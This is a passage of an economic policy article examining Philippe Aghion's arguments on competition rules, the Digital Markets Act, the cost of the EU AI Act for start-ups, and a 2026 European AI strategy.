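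Guersent's argument is stronger on mergers. Once two companies have combined their laboratories and dropped one of their products, an authority can hardly recreate the lost competitor. *Ex post* control could even help the incumbents that worry Aghion, since a large company could buy a promising start-up and nobody would learn what it might have become. Aghion's test, the effect on future innovation, is more useful before a merger than after it. His case is stronger for subsidies, because a government can stop paying them or demand the money back, though this may come too late for a rival that has already closed.

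Aghion told the panel that competition policy and industrial policy should both change so that they support each other. He does not want governments to subsidise national champions, and gave DARPA as a model, in which the state chooses a goal and provides the money, and rival teams compete to reach it.

He has some evidence for this. In the June 2026 interview, Aghion and Johnson discussed Aghion's earlier research with Ann Harrison, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Legros on industrial subsidies in China. It found that subsidies had much stronger effects on growth when the state gave them to several firms in the same field. Aghion said he had expected China to get stuck at a middle level of income and had not foreseen that it would combine state support with competition. Chinese manufacturing is rather different from European AI, where there may not be several strong firms to subsidise.

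### Extending the Digital Markets Act

Johnson asked how Europe could build competition into industrial policy when incumbents already had so much power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were strong long before the current AI boom and are now major players in it, although newcomers such as Anthropic have also grown. Aghion replied that Europe should promote data sharing, build on the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and "extend its logic across the AI value chain". The value chain is the series of products that go into an AI service, from chips and computing centres to models and applications.

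The DMA places duties on "gatekeepers", the platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, it has a market value of at least €75 billion and a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above competitors' products in its search results. The services listed in the 2022 text include search engines, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such.

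Aghion did not say which duties he would extend, but some could protect the start-up that sells CV-sorting software. It may rent computing power and a model from a cloud company that sells its own recruitment software. A rule modelled on the DMA could forbid the cloud company to charge the start-up more than it charges its own recruitment division, or to use the start-up's data to build a rival product. It could also require the cloud company to let customers switch providers easily.

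The DMA is an *ex ante* law, since gatekeepers must follow its rules even if no one has shown that they caused harm. So Aghion accepts advance rules for companies large enough to shut others out, but he prefers *ex post* control for subsidies, mergers and health data, where he thinks waiting for permission slows down useful projects.

Open-source models could also help newcomers, as Aghion told the French Parliament in March 2024. Anyone can download such a model and build on it, so a start-up does not have to train its own or depend on a single supplier. But it still has to pay for computing, much of which is sold by the large cloud companies, so open source can only partly substitute for rules on dominant firms.

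### What he said about the AI Act

In the same answer, Aghion told Johnson, "We should regulate AI, but not too much," and added that Europe may even have to revise parts of the AI Act so that it does not become a barrier to entry. He then turned to the need for more computing power.

Aghion's statement is cautious. He accepted that AI needs regulation, and he did not claim that the Act already keeps firms out or name the parts he would revise. Six months earlier, he had made a similar point about European rules in general. Euronews (2025) reported that he wanted the EU to simplify rules that discourage new players, and quoted him as saying, "We regulate too much, but we don't invest enough."

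To illustrate the concern about market entry, suppose the Act's high-risk duties cost a maker of CV software €300,000 before it can sell its product. That is 15% of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of €2 million a year, but 0.00015% for a technology giant with revenue of €200 billion. Even if the giant paid the full amount for each of a hundred such products, the total would be 0.015% of its revenue.

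The incumbent might even profit from the rule. In the earlier example based on the 1992 model, a market lead was worth €50 million when better products arrived at a rate of 15% a year. If compliance costs discouraged enough newcomers to cut that rate to 10%, the lead would be worth about €67 million. Its value would rise by nearly €17 million, while the incumbent would pay €300,000 to comply. This result depends entirely on the assumption that the rule deters a third of the better products, and the incumbent would gain almost nothing if it deters almost none.

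### What his research on regulation shows

Aghion has studied a similar question empirically, though for labour law. French firms that reach 50 employees take on extra obligations, including a works council with wider powers, profit-sharing and a formal plan for large redundancies. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold to measure how the expected cost of regulation affects patenting.

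If a firm with 48 employees invents something useful, it will probably want to grow, and growing will bring the extra costs. It therefore has less reason to invent than a firm with 30 employees, which can grow for a while before reaching the threshold. The three economists found that the share of firms that patent drops sharply just below 50 employees. They also found that when demand in firms' export markets rose for reasons outside their control, firms usually innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

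They then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results. The regulation acted like a tax of roughly 2.5% on profits and lowered total innovation by 5% to 6%. About four-fifths of the welfare loss came from firms innovating less, and the rest from fewer firms entering and from labour ending up in the wrong firms. Only incremental innovation suffered. A modest improvement may take a firm just past 50 employees, where the new costs cancel out the gain, while a breakthrough lets it grow enough that the costs hardly matter.

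This is good evidence that firms respond to regulatory costs before they have to pay them, but the numbers are harder to apply to the AI Act. French labour law adds duties when a firm grows, so a firm can avoid them by staying small. The Act's high-risk duties depend on what the software is for, so they apply to a maker of CV software whatever its size. A start-up can avoid them only by choosing a different product. The three economists also measured how much the rules reduced innovation, but not how much they benefited workers. Similarly, the €300,000 in the example does not account for job applicants whom the software might treat unfairly.

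The study is more relevant to the relief that Aghion's argument seems to call for. Small firms with lighter duties lose that relief when they grow, which creates a threshold much like the French one. The Digital Omnibus gave relief to slightly larger companies, which helps them but also moves the threshold to a larger size. A firm just below the new limit may hesitate to grow. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by making compliance cheaper for everyone, for instance with free testing tools and standard forms. This would help small firms most because the fixed cost of compliance is largest relative to their size.

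Safety is another reason not to rely on company size. If a start-up with ten employees sells CV-screening software to 500 employers, a flaw in it can harm as many applicants as the same flaw in a large company's product.

### How much the Act costs

Defenders of the Act can reply that it places few or no requirements on most AI systems. On this view, the cost in the example is real but affects a limited part of the market, and critics exaggerate when they call the whole Act a burden on European AI.

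The reply is right about the text of the law, but start-ups first have to find out which rules apply to them. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research body, assessed 106 AI systems used in companies against the draft Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not tell for the remaining 40%. The final text is more precise, so some of that uncertainty will have gone. Still, a founder who is unsure may have to pay a lawyer to learn that the product needs no further compliance work.

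An early estimate suggests that €300,000 is high but not absurd for a high-risk system. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had helped estimate the costs for the European Commission, discussed them in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A company with no quality management system (procedures for checking and documenting its work) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. For the start-up in the example, maintenance alone would be 3.6% of revenue. But the researchers stressed that many companies already had such a system, so their extra costs would be far lower. The final Act also lets a provider match its system to the size of its organisation.

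These figures are forecasts based on the 2021 proposal. Companies cannot yet know what full compliance costs for most high-risk systems, because neither the duties nor most of the technical standards are in place. Any current figure for how many newcomers the Act has kept out of the high-risk market, including zero, is therefore a guess.

The argument about entry is weaker for foundation models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but chips, electricity and skilled staff cost them far more than documentation does. O and Mensch both thought that Mistral could manage. Weaker duties could also hurt newcomers in other markets, who need information from the developers whose models they use. A revision aimed at market entry would therefore most help small makers of high-risk applications, for whom lawmakers have so far mainly postponed the costs.

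Aghion has said that regulation can be an advantage. In July 2026, DW's *AI: Why Europe is falling behind, and how it can catch up* quoted him as expecting demand for "a more ethical AI, an AI that avoids some dangers". He said that people want protection and that some regulation would make European AI more attractive. Bengio and colleagues had made nearly the same prediction in 2023. Aghion also thought Europe should develop specialised AI in fields where it is already strong, such as health. He did not show that customers would pay more for regulated AI either. The idea is more plausible for hospitals than for buyers of spam filters, because a hospital may well want proof that someone has tested an unfamiliar start-up's software.

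### The strategy of September 2026

On 14 September 2026 a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Its central aim is guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. Europe could develop these systems itself or secure access to foreign ones. The strategy concentrates on the second option because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

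Aghion was a member of the Senior Expert Council, which reviewed drafts and gave strategic advice, while a separate group of research leads did most of the writing. Other members included Vestager, Bengio and Acemoglu, who expects much less growth from AI than Aghion does. The strategy states that it is not a consensus document and that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so Aghion's membership alone does not show that he supports any particular recommendation.

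Aghion commented on it in his own name, addressing effort rather than rules. trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that he called it essential for the whole Union to increase its efforts tenfold and said AI would undoubtedly determine everyone's future.

Much of the plan is about computing power. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to Stanciuc, and the strategy's target for 2030 is three times that share. If world capacity triples by then, Europe would need nine times its current capacity to meet the target. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German government's council of economic experts and convened the group, said Europe needed another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030 and investment of about €1.3 trillion. She said European companies could not manage this alone, so the EU should do more to attract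 foreign investment. Much of that money might come from the American cloud companies whose power worries Aghion, which would make his proposal to extend the DMA more important.

The strategy takes the dangers of AI more seriously than the French AI Commission's 2024 report did. It warns of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, and of humans losing control over AI systems. Aghion signed both texts. He may have changed his mind, or he may have joined the later project for its economic proposals. None of his own 2026 remarks quoted here mentions a loss of control, and the "some dangers" he mentioned in July could mean many things.

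Some of the strategy's more than 40 recommendations concern safety directly, such as protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats and bringing leading AI experts into the European institutions. Another is to make Europe the world leader in testing and security technology. This fits Aghion's remark that regulation can attract customers, because companies buy more testing when the law or their clients require it. New firms could also enter that market, so safety rules may create business for some start-ups even if they are a barrier for others.

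### The remarks of November 2026

Aghion returned to the subject of market entry in Brussels in November. According to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026), he urged the EU to encourage new players in the AI market, ease its restrictions on state aid, and better protect workers against technological disruption. This protection is for people whose jobs AI may change or destroy, and is separate from the safety of AI systems. Encouraging new players could include revising the AI Act, but it could equally mean funding, access to computing or stricter rules for dominant firms.

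Aghion's request on state aid repeats what he told the antitrust panel three years earlier. Benoît Cœuré, then president of the French competition authority, warned on that panel that if each government subsidised its own companies, the countries with the healthiest public finances would win, and that France was not one of them. His objection still applies, because looser rules could let Germany outspend its neighbours and leave a newcomer in a poorer country worse off than before. Aghion's proposal for a DARPA-style agency would reduce this risk if several countries paid into it and firms from all of them could compete for the money. He told DW that France and Germany could start one together and let others join, since he doubted that all 27 members would agree.
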